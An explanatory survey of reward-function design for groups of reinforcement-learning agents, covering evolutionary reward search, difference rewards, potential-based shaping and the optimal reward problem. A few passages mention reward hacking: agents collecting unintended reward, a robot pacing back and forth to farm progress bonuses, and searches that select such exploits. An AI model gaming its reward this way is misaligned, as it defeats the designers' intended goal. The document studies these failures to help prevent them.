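# Searching for Reward Functions by the Behaviour They Produce in Many Agents

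## What a reward function does and how it can be scored

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal called the reward. The reward function is the rule that produces this signal, and it determines much of what the program learns to do. Engineers usually write reward functions by hand and adjust them when they dislike the resulting behaviour. Since the early 1990s, researchers have also automated this work with search procedures that train programs on many reward functions and keep the functions that lead to good behaviour. When several programs learn side by side, a reward function is also an incentive. The behaviour it makes worthwhile for each program depends on how that program learns and what the others do, so judging the function requires looking at what the whole group does under it.

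### Learning from reward

The learner is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each time step the agent observes the state of the environment (where a robot stands, say, and how full its battery is), chooses an action, and receives a reward and a new state. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, often a neural network that gives each available action a probability. Training changes the policy so as to increase the return, which is the sum of rewards over time, usually with less weight on later ones:

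G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward counts for about 35% as much if it arrives ten steps later.

Rewards can be rare. In chess, the natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, so the agent has to work out from a single number which of its moves led to the result. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

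With several agents, the next state depends on the actions of all of them, and each has its own reward function. The rewards may be exactly opposed, as in a two-player game, or identical, as in a team, but most situations fall in between. For any one agent, the other learners are part of the environment, and they keep changing. An action that earned a high reward early in training may stop doing so because another agent has learned something new, and the convergence guarantees that hold for a single learner in a stable environment no longer apply.

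A shared reward adds a second credit problem, between agents. If ten agents' contributions to a team total vary independently and by the same amount, each agent's own conduct accounts for a tenth of the variation in its reward, and the rest is noise for its learning. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) adds that learners have trouble telling a teammate's exploratory moves from chance, and that this gets harder when each agent observes only part of the environment.

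### Evaluation and guidance

*Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes two jobs that a reward function can do. The first is to evaluate policies by ranking them on their expected total reward. The second is to guide the agent, which computes or learns values from the reward and uses them to choose its actions. Usually a single function does both jobs, and it can be very good at one and poor at the other.

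In 2016, Reddy, Celani, Sejnowski and Vergassola trained a simulated glider to gain altitude on columns of rising air. They first rewarded it at the end of each flight for the height it had gained, with a large penalty for touching the ground, but it failed to learn over flights of realistic length. A reward at every one-second step that combined the vertical speed of the wind with its vertical acceleration worked best. Height gained was the right way to rank two finished flights, but the glider received that reward only once per two-and-a-half-minute flight, or about once every 150 decisions.

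Appetite shows the same split. Animals cannot sense most of the nutritional value of their food, let alone its effect on how many descendants they will have, but they can taste sweetness. Taste is a good guide when food resembles what their ancestors ate, but may be a poor one otherwise. Singh, Lewis and colleagues based a method on this comparison in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. They score a reward function by the expected fitness, over a range of environments, of an agent that learns from it. Fitness can be any rule that turns the whole history of the agent's life into one number.

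A reward function that helps an agent learn can still be a poor measure of how well the agent performs. For example, a bonus for visiting places the agent has not seen lately helps it find food that moves around. But if the same bonus were used to rank policies, an agent that wandered constantly would rank above one that had eaten. Similarly, a chess program that earns points for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

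An agent with unlimited time, knowledge and foresight could compute the best policy directly from the evaluation function, so a separate guidance reward is useful only because real agents are limited. For example, a planner that looks three moves ahead gets no help from a reward ten moves away, but a small reward along the route can make up for that. Agents in a team are also uncertain about what their teammates will do, and more individual planning can't remove that uncertainty. Liu and colleagues give each agent a perfect model of how its world works, but it still has to estimate its teammate's next action from past frequencies. Finding the best guidance reward is known in this literature as the optimal reward problem. Because the best reward depends on these limits, it suits a particular learner working with particular agents and may suit others less well.

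### The two loops

Nobody can predict from a reward function alone how a group of limited learners will behave under it, so the usual approach is to train them and observe what they do. A search that works this way has two loops. In the inner loop, agents learn under a fixed candidate reward. The slower outer loop scores the candidates by the behaviour they produced and proposes new ones.

```
candidates = a starting set of reward functions
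repeat:
    for each candidate reward:
        for each of several random seeds:
            create untrained agents
            train them on the candidate reward    # inner loop
            record what the trained agents do
        compute the outer score from the records
    select the best-scoring candidates
    make new candidates from them
until the budget runs out
return the candidate with the best score
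```

The agents learn from the candidate reward in the inner loop. The outer loop uses a separate score for evaluation, which the agents never need to receive. This separation makes the procedure computationally demanding, and even a modest search with 20 candidates per round, 5 seeds per candidate and 50 rounds needs 5,000 complete training runs.

Searches often generate new candidates using techniques from evolutionary computation, a family of search methods modelled on natural selection. For example, a reward might have two weights, one for parcels delivered and one for collisions. Mutation makes a small random change, such as moving the collision weight from −0.20 to −0.25. Crossover makes a new candidate from parts of two parents, such as the delivery weight of one and the collision weight of the other. Selection determines which candidates become parents, usually by score and sometimes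 with an allowance for variety.

Bai, Cheng and Jin (2023), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, describe three common forms of evolutionary search. Genetic algorithms use all three operators on lists of numbers or symbols. Evolution strategies suit long lists of continuous numbers. They draw a batch of offspring at random around a central point, score them, and move the centre towards the best few. In genetic programming, each candidate is a small program, often stored as a tree so crossover can swap whole branches. A reward function found this way may be a formula a person can read.

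Gradient search estimates how the outer score would change if each number in the reward function changed slightly, then moves all the numbers a little in the direction that improves the score. This can take far fewer trials than random variation. But the reward affects the score only through the agents' learning, so the method has to trace or estimate its effect through the whole training process, which is difficult. Evolutionary methods avoid this because they need only the score at the end.

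Another choice is what the agents carry over from one round to the next. Bai and colleagues call a search Darwinian if every generation of agents starts untrained, and Lamarckian if agents inherit what earlier ones learned while their settings evolve. In population-based training, their example of inheritance, a weaker learner copies the network and settings of a stronger one and then perturbs the settings. Starting untrained discards what earlier agents learned, but in a search over rewards, inheritance makes the score less reliable, because a candidate reward can get credit for skills its agents learned under an earlier one.

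### Why the team total can mislead

The outer score is usually the final result, such as points, goals or parcels delivered. An invented example shows what this score can miss. Suppose 60 parcels reach a depot each shift, and two identical robots, A and B, carry them to the vans. Either robot could carry all 60 alone, but no more. One candidate reward, "team reward", gives both robots a point for every parcel either one delivers. The other, "individual reward", gives each robot a point for every parcel it delivers itself.

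Under team pay, robot A happens to learn its route early. Robot B hasn't learned its route yet and gets in A's way, so the total falls whenever B moves, and B learns to park in a corner. Under own pay, both robots keep working and carry 30 parcels each. The depot then replaces one robot with an old machine that carries 10 parcels a shift, and the other robot keeps the policy it has learned.

| | Team pay | Own pay |
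|---|---|---|
| Carried by A and by B | 60 and 0 | 30 and 30 |
| Team total | 60 | 60 |
| Total after the old machine replaces A | 10 | 40 |
| Total after the old machine replaces B | 60 | 40 |

By the team total the two rewards tie. Even the average over both replacements barely separates them, at 35 against 40. The worst case does, at 10 against 40. (Own pay has its own dangers: robots that compete for parcels may block each other, and a different layout of the depot could reverse the ranking.)

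The numbers are made up, but the literature does describe agents like the parked robot, and calls them lazy agents. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a report on the field's difficulties, describes the same mechanism: once one agent has a useful policy, a second agent's exploration can disturb it, so the second learns to stay inactive. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023), in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, also observe that a team can solve its task without cooperative behaviour emerging. To address this, they estimate whether an individual agent's observations have a causal relation to the team's reward, and penalise agents whose observations have none. They report that this improved both the team's results and the agents' individual abilities.

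A shared reward does not always make agents idle. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which trains a group of language-model agents on one collective signal with no individual credit, cites experiments from 2020 and 2022 in the combat game StarCraft. Agents in those experiments learned independently from the team reward alone and matched methods built to divide the credit. The paper also cites hide-and-seek players that developed a division of labour under a team reward. In both cases, unlike robots A and B, the agents shared the parameters of one policy. This may partly explain their success, since anything one agent learned was immediately available to the rest.

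### What else a search can measure

One training run is weak evidence for choosing a reward. With another random seed, B might have learned first, or both robots might have settled into useful routes. Scoring a candidate over many runs gives the spread of its scores as well as the average. The runs can also vary the learning algorithm, because a reward may work only with the one used in the search. The method of Singh and colleagues scores rewards across a range of environments, and a reward that does well in all of them is less likely to owe its success to one map. Replacement tests similarly check whether success depends on particular partners, and they take little extra compute because they reuse existing agents.

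A measure of how agents divide work has to suit the task. Liu and colleagues built one for a small world in which two agents must gather food and repair a shelter. For each agent, they divide the number of times it gathered food by the number of times it did either job, then take the difference between the two fractions. If one agent gathers 9 times and repairs once (0.9), while the other gathers twice and repairs 8 times (0.2), the specialisation score is 0.7. A score of 1 means the roles are completely separate, even if the agents' effort is unequal. For example, the score is 1 when one agent gathers full-time and the other makes a single repair and then idles, so the amount of work done has to be reported alongside the score.

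Learning speed matters wherever training is costly or agents learn while in use. A search can reward speed without a separate term if it scores performance over the agent's whole life, as the fitness rule of Singh and colleagues allows. A slow learner then scores lower because it performs poorly for longer, which a score based only on final performance would not reflect.

Exploits are harder to measure. Agents sometimes find ways to collect reward that nobody intended, and if the outer score has the same flaw, the search will select for these exploits. Counting suspicious events helps when the designer can foresee the exploit; otherwise someone has to watch the behaviour. Measures also start to conflict as more are added. A designer can add them up, which requires deciding how many parcels an even workload is worth, or can keep every candidate that no other beats on every measure and choose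 among those by hand.

### Two meanings of "multi-agent"

The term "multi-agent" describes two arrangements in work on reward search. In one, as in the depot, the agents are learners trained under the candidate reward. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) uses this arrangement. A language model writes rewards for a cooperating team and gets feedback on the overall result, how the agents' actions depend on one another, and how the workload is divided among them.

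In other systems, the many agents design the reward function. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), one language-model role, the planner, reads a task description and proposes several measurements of success. A second role, the coder, turns each into a Python program, tests it on sample data and writes another program to rank the candidates. Because language models also supply the outer score, a misreading of the task could affect both the score and the reward. *R²E* (2026) also divides the design work among specialised roles, moves from broad exploration to refinement during the search, and keeps a pool of the best rewards found so far. Neither system requires more than one learner in the inner loop.

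The word "agent" can refer to the designer of a reward function or to a learner trained on it. In *RF-Agent* (2026), the "agent" is a single language model that searches a tree of reward functions, and its "action" is to write one. The system then trains a policy on that reward and returns the results as feedback. The number of designers need not match the number of learners, since several language models could design a reward for one robot, and one engineer could design a reward for a thousand traders. From here on, "multi-agent" without further qualification refers to many agents that learn under a candidate reward, because the incentives arise among the learners.

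## 1991 to 2008: Inherited rewards and private rewards for team members

Research on rewards for groups of learners began separately in artificial life and engineering. In artificial life, a field that builds simulated organisms to study how living things adapt, David Ackley and Michael Littman gave each creature in a population an inherited reward function, and survival determined which functions spread. In engineering, David Wolpert, Kagan Tumer and Adrian Agogino, at NASA's Ames Research Center, started from a team's objective and worked out what reward each member should get. Their theory lets a designer check a reward for two properties before training any agent on it.

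### Creatures that inherit their reward

Ackley and Littman (1991) put their creatures on a grid with food, predators and hiding places. On each turn a creature moved one cell in one of four directions, and what happened next depended on the cell it entered. Eating gave it energy. It died if its energy ran out or a predator killed it. Once it had enough energy it reproduced, either by cloning itself with a few mutations or by mixing its genes with a neighbour's.

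Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, describe two neural networks in every creature. The action network turns what the creature senses into a move. The evaluation network turns the same information into a single number that rates the creature's situation. The genes fix the weights of the evaluation network for life, so it works as a set of inborn preferences, such as a liking for being near food. They also set the starting weights of the action network, but those change as the creature learns. The reward at each step is the change in the evaluation:

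rₜ = E(xₜ) − E(xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is what the creature senses at time t, and E is its evaluation network. If a step towards a plant raises the evaluation from 0.4 to 0.7, the reward is +0.3, and the creature becomes more likely to make that move in similar situations. If the evaluation falls, the move becomes less likely.

Nothing guarantees that E rewards useful behaviour. A creature might inherit a liking for predators, learn to approach them, and die. The creature's life is the inner loop and reproduction is the outer loop, but the outer loop has no explicit score. A reward function becomes common if the creatures that have it leave many descendants. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, later argued that learning can make an animal better adapted only if it has an innate way to judge how its actions affect its reproduction, and that this "motivation system"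 has to evolve along with the behaviour it evaluates. They give the example of pain. Many things that damage an animal also hurt, so the animal learns to avoid them.

Ackley and Littman compared populations that both evolved and learned with populations that only evolved or only learned, and measured the average time until each population died out. According to Mitchell and Forrest, populations that did both lasted longest, those that only learned lasted almost as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner.

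Early in a run, the genes for evaluating closeness to food hardly varied across the population, while the genes for a newborn's response to food varied a lot. Later this reversed. Ackley and Littman interpreted the change as a form of the Baldwin effect, in which behaviour that animals first have to learn gradually becomes innate. At first, creatures had to learn to approach food, so they needed a reward that favoured it. Once they approached food from birth, they could survive without that reward.

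A simpler model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan, which Mitchell and Forrest also describe, shows how learning can help evolution in this way. A network has 20 connections, and only one of about a million possible settings works. Evolution alone never found it, because a network with 19 correct connections scored no better than one with none. Hinton and Nowlan then allowed some connections to be left open, and each network tried random settings for them up to 1,000 times in its lifetime. Networks that were nearly right could now find the working setting and leave more offspring, and evolution then found it too.

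### A modern repeat of the experiment

The original experiment was hard to assess. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) point out in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* that it was published without code, learning rates, confidence intervals or statistical tests. They rebuilt the world on a 100 × 100 grid and ran 4,000 trials with each kind of population, stopping any trial that reached 2,000 steps.

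| Population | Mean survival in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random walk | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The order of the three main groups matches the original. Evolution without learning did worse than even a random walk, a result Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo do not explain. Adding inheritance to learning gained only about 60 steps, or 6%, and that gain can't be credited entirely to the inherited reward, because the creatures also inherited their starting behaviour. Separating the two effects would require a population whose creatures inherit their evaluation networks but start with random action networks, and neither experiment included one.

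The form of the learner made more difference. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also built creatures that used short lists of weighted rules instead of both networks. With learning alone, these creatures survived 1,149 steps on average, longer than the neural creatures did with both learning and evolution.

The cap of 2,000 steps rules out some effects that Ackley and Littman saw in runs of more than three million steps, such as shielding. When a creature's inherited behaviour is already good, it can survive with a badly adapted evaluation network, so selection no longer removes the bad reward. This is a problem for any search that judges rewards by survival, because once behaviour no longer depends on the reward, the reward can deteriorate without affecting the score. Simulations with birth and death from the 2020s face the same problem.

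### Two properties of a private reward

In Wolpert and Tumer's theory of collectives, a function G(z) measures the team's result, where z is the full state of the system, including every agent's part in it. Each agent i learns from its own private reward, gᵢ(z). The aim is to find private rewards that lead the agents to a high G.

The reward should be aligned with the team's objective, a property that the theory calls factoredness. Agogino and Tumer, in *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Multi-Rover Systems*, define it strictly. A private reward is factored if

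gᵢ(z) ≥ gᵢ(z′) exactly when G(z) ≥ G(z′)

for every pair of states z and z′ that differ only in agent i's part. So whenever one agent changes its behaviour and the others stay as they are, its own reward and the team's result go up or down together.

Many rewards meet this condition some of the time, so Agogino and Tumer, in *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Evolving Coordination*, published in 2008, also define a degree of factoredness:

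factoredness of gᵢ = ∫∫ u[(gᵢ(z) − gᵢ(z′)) × (G(z) − G(z′))] dz′ dz ÷ ∫∫ dz′ dz

The function u is 1 if the product inside it is positive and 0 otherwise. The product is positive when both differences have the same sign, so the formula gives the share of comparisons on which the private reward and the team's result agree.

The reward should also respond more to the agent's own behaviour than to everyone else's. The earlier rover paper calls this learnability and the 2008 paper calls it agent-sensitivity:

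λᵢ(z) = average over z′ of |gᵢ(z) − gᵢ(z with agent i's part taken from z′)| ÷ |gᵢ(z) − gᵢ(z with all other parts taken from z′)|

The numerator measures how much agent i's reward changes when agent i acts differently, and the denominator measures how much it changes when the other agents do. The fraction is a signal-to-noise ratio, and when it is high, the agent can see the effect of its own actions in its reward.

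### The difference reward

The team total is perfectly aligned but noisy. A purely local reward, which pays each agent for what it achieves itself, has no noise from the others but may be badly aligned. The difference reward is an attempt to get both properties:

Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ + cᵢ)

Here z₋ᵢ is everything agent i doesn't affect, and cᵢ is a fixed default that replaces everything it does affect. Often the default is equivalent to removing the agent, in which case Dᵢ is the team's result minus the team's result without the agent.

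Alignment follows in one line. Take two states z and z′ that differ only in agent i's part. The subtracted term is the same in both, so it cancels:

Dᵢ(z) − Dᵢ(z′) = G(z) − G(z′)

Any change in the agent's behaviour therefore alters its difference reward by exactly as much as it alters the team's result, and the designer's choice of default affects only the noise.

For example, suppose two rovers can each observe either site A, worth 10, or site B, worth 6. Each site counts once, no matter how many rovers observe it. Under the local reward, each rover receives the value of the site it observes.

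| Rover 1 | Rover 2 | Team result G | Rover 1's difference reward | Rover 1's local reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 |
| B | A | 16 | 16 − 10 = 6 | 6 |
| A | B | 16 | 16 − 6 = 10 | 10 |
| B | B | 6 | 6 − 6 = 0 | 6 |

When both rovers are at A, each has a difference reward of 0, because the other would have observed the site anyway. If rover 1 moves to B, its difference reward and the team's result both rise by 6. The same move lowers its local reward by 4, so under that reward both rovers stay at A and neither observes B. The local reward matches G in one of rover 1's two comparisons (when rover 2 is at B), so its factoredness is one half.

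With only two rovers, the difference reward has no advantage over the team total in noise. When each arrangement is compared with the one in which both rovers have switched sites, the sensitivity ratio averages 1.07 for either reward. The difference reward does have an advantage when there are more agents.

Suppose 100 rovers each search their own patch of ground, the team total is the sum of their finds, and each rover's finds vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1. One rover makes a change that adds 1 to its average. The other 99 make the total vary with a standard deviation of √99, or about 10, so the rover can learn almost nothing from a single trial. It would have to average about 400 trials to reduce that noise to half the gain, compared with 36 trials in a team of ten. With a difference reward, the finds of the other 99 cancel out because they appear in both terms.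 In tasks where the agents interact more, only part of the noise cancels.

### The rover experiments

Agogino and Tumer tested the theory on simulated planetary rovers that observe points of interest on a flat surface. An observation is worth the point's value divided by the squared distance to the rover, with a minimum distance so that the result can't become infinite. Only the closest rover's observation of each point counts. For a point worth 10, with the nearest rover at a squared distance of 25 and the next at 100, the team gets 10/25 = 0.4. Without the nearest rover it would get 10/100 = 0.1, so that rover's difference reward for the point is 0.3. A rover that isn't the closest to any point gets 0.

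In the 2008 paper, each rover uses eight sensors to detect roughly where the points and the other rovers are, and a small neural network turns the readings into a movement. Each rover has its own pool of ten networks. It usually picks the best one, alters it at random and drives with it for 15 steps. The rover then scores the network with the private reward, returns it to the pool and deletes the worst network there. Evolution trains the policies, while the rewards stay fixed, so the experiment compares three rewards and does not search for new ones. Agogino and Tumer judged the rovers by G, whichever reward the rovers had learned from.

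In the main experiments, 30 rovers started at the centre of a 75 × 75 world with 30 points. When the points moved to new random positions for each episode, rovers with the difference reward did best, and those with the local reward did especially badly because they crowded around the same valuable points. In a harder version, the world never reset, and points kept vanishing and appearing over 3,000 steps. Rovers that learned from the team total improved at first and then only slowly. Those with the local reward improved and then got worse as they became better at competing with one another, while those with the difference reward kept improving.

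The advantage grew as the team grew from five rovers to 70. With only five rovers in the changing world, the local reward did as well as the team total, because the rovers rarely met and had little to compete over. So whether a reward is aligned can depend on how crowded the world is.

The paper reports gains of up to 400% over the team total, but it measures them as improvement above rovers that moved at random. In the changing world without sensor noise, the final scores for teams of all sizes, random rovers included, lie between roughly 1,050 and 1,350 after an adjustment for team size, a difference of less than 30%. The ranking of the rewards is therefore more informative than the 400% figure.

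The ranking also depended on the length of training. In the earlier rover paper, with ten rovers and points that did not move, rovers trained on the local reward did better at first. They quickly learned to drive towards points, but then their performance levelled off and rovers trained on the team total overtook them. A reward search with a short inner loop would have wrongly ranked the local reward above the team total.

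Agogino and Tumer also tested the rovers with worse information. With sensor noise as high as 80% of the signal, the difference reward still performed much better than the other rewards. Rovers with the local reward did slightly better as noise increased, apparently because the noise stopped them from learning some harmful habits. When rovers could detect others only within 4 units, about 1% of the world, those with the difference reward did almost as well as with full information. Rovers that had to estimate the team total from what they could see did much worse, and needed a detection radius of over 20 units to beat those with the local reward.

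Performance with the difference reward dipped at a radius of 10 units and recovered at 5. A shorter radius makes the reward less aligned but also less noisy, and the two effects change at different rates. Agogino and Tumer say the balance depends on the task. A designer can't calculate from the theory how much sensitivity makes up for a given loss of alignment, and so still has to train the agents to find out which compromise works.

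### Teams that evolve together

In *Shaping Fitness Functions for Coevolving Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Colby and Tumer (2012) applied difference rewards to cooperative coevolution, in which each position on a team has its own evolving population of networks. The algorithm forms a team by drawing one network from each population, tests the team, and scores each network. In the standard version, every member gets the team's score, so a good network can die out because it was drawn with bad partners.

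They tried three alternatives. The first gave each member its difference reward. The second added leniency, which tests a network in several teams and keeps its best score. The number of teams per network started at ten and fell by one every 200 generations. The third added a hall of fame, a record of the best teams so far. Half of a network's score was its difference reward in its current team, and the other half was how much the best recorded team's result changed when the network replaced its counterpart in that team.

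The tests used teams of 10 to 100 agents. Difference rewards improved the team's result by up to 50% over the standard method, and adding the hall of fame raised the gain to as much as 75%. On average, the hall-of-fame version was 48.7% better than the standard one, and its lead grew with team size. Leniency made little difference to teams of ten but helped larger ones. Some of these gains may come from extra computation, because the lenient and hall-of-fame versions test more teams in each generation. This doesn't affect the comparison between the team's score and the plain difference reward, which both use the same number of teams.

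One of the two tasks was a version of the rover problem. In the other, agents had to spread out over a plane, and G was the average distance from each agent to its nearest neighbour. Removing an agent worked poorly as a counterfactual here, because it leaves more room for the rest and the agents would have had to learn from very small differences. Colby and Tumer instead replaced the agent with a default one at a fixed distance. The rover task is the clearer test, because the formula they print for the spreading task contains only the team's result with the default agent in place, without the subtraction that defines a difference reward.

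### What the designer has to know

To calculate a difference reward, the designer needs a formula or simulator for G and a way to work out what would have happened without the agent. This is easy in the rover problem, because the designer only needs the position of the next-closest rover to each point. But the calculation keeps the other rovers' recorded paths fixed, even though rovers sense one another and might have driven elsewhere without rover i. If an agent affects everything in the system, there is nothing to cancel, so the subtracted term becomes a constant and the agent is back to learning from the team total.

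In the earlier depot example, a robot's difference reward depends heavily on the counterfactual. Robots A and B carry 30 parcels each, though either could carry all 60. If the designer removes B's deliveries from the record, the total falls to 30 and B's difference reward is 30. But if B had been absent, A would have carried all 60, so the correct difference reward is 0. The simpler calculation isn't aligned with G because it rewards B for taking parcels from A, which doesn't change the total. The correct calculation is aligned, but it gives B no reason to leave its corner. A reward aligned with G won't measure the value of having a second working robot if G doesn't measure it.

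Alignment also covers only changes by one agent at a time. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. As Agogino and Tumer note, the Nash equilibria of a factored system are local maxima of G, so no single agent can improve the team's result, though two agents changing together might. Suppose the two-rover example also had a site C, worth 30 but only if both rovers observe it. With one rover at A and the other at B, the team gets 16, and a rover that goes to C alone loses its whole difference reward. Both would have to move at once to get 30. Colby and Tumer added the hall of fame partly because coevolution tends to settle on stable teams that aren't the best ones.

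### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

When a reward arrives too rarely to learn from, as the simulated glider's reward for height did, designers can add a bonus for progress, a method called reward shaping. Agents may then pursue the bonus instead of the original goal. If a robot gets a point for every step towards its destination and loses nothing for stepping back, it can collect points forever by walking back and forth.

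In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer picks a function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number, such as a higher one for states closer to the destination. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over three steps, starting from s₀, the discounted bonuses add up to

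[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

All the terms in between cancel. As the number of steps grows, the factor in front of the last potential shrinks towards zero, so the sum approaches −Φ(s₀) if Φ is bounded. If the task ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero and gets the same result. This amount depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return from that state shifts equally and the best policy does not change.

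Suppose γ = 0.9, the robot's current position has a potential of 5, and the next position has a potential of 6. A step forward earns 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 0.4. The step back earns 0.9 × 5 − 6 = −1.5, or −1.35 after discounting, for a total of −0.95. Standing still for two steps earns −0.5 and then −0.45 after discounting, which is also −0.95, so the robot gains nothing by walking back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any bonus without this form changes the best policy in some environment with some original reward.

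Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the result to several learners in 2011. If every other agent's policy is fixed, the argument above applies to the remaining agent. The bonus shifts all its returns from a given state by the same amount, so its best responses to the others don't change. This holds for every agent, so the Nash equilibria don't change either, even if each agent has a different potential. But shaping changes what the agents explore, so when there are several equilibria it can affect which one they reach, as Devlin and Kudenko's experiments also showed. Their theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a shaped team will do as well as an unshaped one.

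It also means that shaping can't fix a bad incentive. Under the local reward in the original two-site example, the only equilibrium has both rovers at A, and no potential function will change that. The difference reward changes the equilibrium because it replaces the local reward with one aligned to the team's result. Shaping is useful when the incentives are already right but the agents are slow to learn from them.

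Ackley and Littman's reward has the same form as a shaping bonus with γ = 1, but it is not added to any other reward. Over a creature's life it adds up to the last evaluation minus the first. For a creature that maximised this total, only its final situation would matter. But the creatures learned from each change as it happened, so the evaluation network could still guide their behaviour along the way. The guarantee about optimal policies applies to agents that maximise their whole return.

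The choice of potential matters for more limited learners, and a search can improve it. Bai and colleagues describe how Elfwing and co-workers used a genetic algorithm to evolve the weights of a shaping bonus together with the settings of the learning algorithm, for agents that had to capture food. When the bonus is restricted to potential-based form, such a search can change how well the agents learn but not which policies are optimal. Searches for team rewards from 2009 onward mostly dropped this restriction.

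## 2009 to 2014: The best reward for a limited agent, then for a team

In the theory of collectives, a designer derives each agent's reward from the team's objective without considering how the agents learn. Starting in 2009, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and their co-workers instead took an agent's limits as given and searched for the reward function under which it performed best. Their first experiments had one learner in the inner loop, and by 2014 they had moved on to teams of two.

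### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, define the optimal reward for a particular agent A, which includes its learning algorithm. The definition also needs a set R of reward functions that the agent can use, a probability distribution P over environments, and a fitness function F. The optimal reward is

r\* = arg max over r in R of E[F(h)], with e ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), e⟩

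Evaluating a reward r means drawing an environment e from P and letting agent A live in it while learning from r. F scores the resulting history h. E is the average score over many environments and lives, and "arg max" picks the reward with the highest average.

Designers ordinarily reward the agent directly for whatever raises its fitness. Singh and colleagues pointed out in 2010 that if R includes this direct reward, the optimal reward can never do worse. Whether it does better depends on the agent. A appears inside the average, so changing the agent's learning rate, planning depth or initial values can change the histories and therefore the optimal reward. A designer who improves the learning algorithm may have to repeat the search.

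Singh and colleagues expected the two loops to capture different kinds of knowledge. The reward function is the same in every environment, so the search should build into it what the environments have in common. The agent should learn what is particular to its own environment.

### Hungry-Thirsty

The first experiment uses a 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps in them. One corner always has food and another has water. These corners stay the same for an agent's whole life but differ between environments, which gives 12 layouts. The agent can move in four directions, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only if the agent isn't thirsty, and it relieves hunger for one step. Drinking ends thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent gains one point of fitness for each step on which it isn't hungry. Drinking earns no fitness, but an agent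 that stays beside the food soon becomes thirsty and can't eat.

The agent learns by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of estimates. Q(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent expects after taking action a in state s. After each step it updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

r is the reward, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions b available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ is 0.99. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one.

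The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so a candidate is a set of four numbers between −1 and 1. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 of them, with lives of 75,000 steps. They ran each candidate with several learning rates and rates of random action and kept its best average, so a candidate couldn't lose merely because one learning rate didn't suit it. This was the best reward they found:

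| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Fed | 1.0 | 0.5 |

They compared it with rewards based on fitness alone, which ignore thirst and have one value for being fed and another for being hungry. Many of the 3,240 candidates beat the best fitness-based reward throughout the agent's life.

The difference comes from the top row of the table. A hungry agent gets −0.01 if it isn't thirsty and −0.05 if it is, so the reward contains a thirst penalty of 0.04. Singh and colleagues leave the bottom row out of this calculation because the agent is so rarely fed. The values in that row therefore have little effect on the score, which may be why the row can, oddly, give a higher reward for being thirsty.

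A thirst penalty helps because the benefit of drinking comes late. Under a reward based on fitness alone, an agent that drinks gets no reward until it has crossed the grid and eaten. If the food is five moves away, the chance of arriving before thirst returns is only about 60%. Q-learning then passes the value of the meal back towards the water one step at a time, over many trips. With the penalty, the agent's reward improves by 0.04 as soon as it drinks. It can learn to drink from that alone, and it then spends more of its time able to eat.

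An invented round trip shows what goes wrong with a large penalty. Say the trip between water and food takes 20 steps, of which the agent spends 10 hungry and thirsty, 8 hungry but not thirsty, and 2 fed and not thirsty. Ignoring discounting, the best reward gives it

10 × (−0.05) + 8 × (−0.01) + 2 × 0.5 = 0.42

An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking gets 20 × (−0.01) = −0.2, so the trip is worth making. If the penalty is raised to 0.2, being hungry and thirsty costs 0.21 per step. The trip then earns −1.18, while staying at the water still earns −0.2. Staying becomes the better choice once the penalty exceeds about 0.1.

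The real agents behaved in the same way. Some rewards kept agents free of thirst far more of the time than the best reward did, but agents with those rewards seldom ate. The only rewards that beat the fitness-based ones had a positive thirst penalty within a narrow range around the peak at 0.04.

### A reward that suits the learner's starting point

The same search also produced a result about the learner. The simplest fitness-based reward, which gives a positive number for being fed and 0 for everything else, did very badly. A fitness-based reward that could also give a small negative number for being hungry did much better.

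In theory these two kinds of reward are equivalent. Suppose one reward gives 0.51 when the agent is fed and 0 otherwise, and another gives 0.5 when it is fed and −0.01 otherwise. The second is lower by 0.01 at every step. Over an endless life with γ = 0.99, this lowers the return of every policy by 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, so the best policy is the same.

But the agent's estimates start at random values very close to 0. Under the first reward, they stay near 0 and the agent mostly follows arbitrary preferences until it happens to eat. Under the second, when an action leads to no food, its estimate soon falls below those of untried actions, so the agent tries those next. Singh and colleagues suggest that this probably explains the gap. An agent with high starting estimates would explore under either reward, so the negative number should lose much of its advantage.

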